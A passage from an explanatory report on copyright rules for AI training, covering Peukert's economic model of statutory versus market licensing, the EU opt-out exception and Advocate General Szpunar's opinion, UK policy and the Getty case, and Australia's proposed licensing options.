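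The licensing market may rank too far behind the statutory licence because creators receive about 96% of the income they share with developers, $32.2 billion against $1.3 billion. Real licences cost developers far less. Meta's estimate of OpenAI's spending on data was about 3% of OpenAI's computing bill. If market royalties were lower, the statutory licence's advantage would probably shrink.

The statutory royalty, which Peukert calls modest, takes nearly half of developers' sales. They pay creators $2.2 billion and keep $2.3 billion. His formula for developers' profits also leaves out the cost of running their models. A start-up that spent half its revenue on computing would have almost nothing left after paying the royalty.

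Peukert says that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. He has published an online version that lets people change the assumptions. He finds that setting the royalty slightly too high does less damage than setting it too low, but if administration is expensive or the AI market is concentrated, the best royalty can fall close to zero. The model leaves out start-ups' decisions about whether to enter, so it can't show which policy would produce the most competition.

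### Rules outside the United States

The policy that ranks last in Peukert's model resembles European Union law. Since 2019, EU law has let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. Owners of online works must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Research organisations can mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

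Under this rule, a developer's right to train on a work depends on whether its owner has opted out, and other developers' licences have little effect on that right. A start-up can train without paying on any work whose owner has not opted out. However, Peukert reports that a few rights holders, such as stock photography sites, account for most opt-outs, so a start-up may still have to buy licences for some of the best collections.

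The EU's highest court has not yet decided how the exception applies to generative AI. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), the court's first case on the subject concerns a Hungarian company's complaint about answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

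Szpunar discussed training anyway, in an opinion that does not bind the court. Under EU law, an exception may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Licensing deals could carry some weight in that test, but he found no conflict. He treated retrieval separately, as an online use that can fall under the special right EU law gives press publishers.

In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the EU's approach as a compromise that spares developers from licensing every work and lets owners keep control. He accepts that an exception without opt-outs could produce larger economic gains, and says the present system needs a standard way to opt out. Meta paid for his research. He and Peukert disagree mainly about whether unpaid creators will keep producing enough new work.

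The United Kingdom considered a similar exception but has backed away from it. British law allows text and data mining for non-commercial research but has no equivalent for companies. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the culture committee noted that an opt-out had stopped being the government's preferred option in March and that ministers had yet to say what they would do instead. She also asked how they were supporting collective licensing for small creators.

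A strict national rule may not reach developers who train abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In 2025, it lost most of its remaining case. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty would ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to reverse that result.

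Australia has no copyright exception for AI training, and its government ruled one out in October 2025. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) describes the three options the government put forward instead: voluntary licences, a compulsory licence and an extended collective licence. An extended collective licence would let a collecting society license non-members' works too, unless they opted out. That could avoid the need to find millions of owners, but the licence would lose much of its value if many of them opted out.

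*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic, have since held out the prospect of billions of dollars of data centre investment in return for an exemption. In September 2026 a senator published government slides that set out two approaches. Both would let owners block training with digital protections, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026). One would distribute payments through a central administrator or an extended collective licence. The other would let a developer that had signed a required number of licensing deals train on all other unprotected works without paying.

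Such a quota could turn selective licensing into a legal advantage. The slides don't give its size, but suppose it required 20 deals at an average of $2 million each. A company like OpenAI might already have enough deals, while a start-up would have to spend $40 million on them before it could use the unprotected works. A quota based on each developer's revenue would be fairer to small companies.

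Rights holders dislike both approaches. In October the News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 other signatories told the prime minister that these approaches would let developers take work without permission, would reduce what owners could charge and would violate international copyright treaties. The signatories included the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells voluntary licences. Harfield reports that opposition grew in November.

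The government has not adopted either approach. Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, said in September that she favoured voluntary licensing, and the government expects to legislate on AI more broadly in early 2027.
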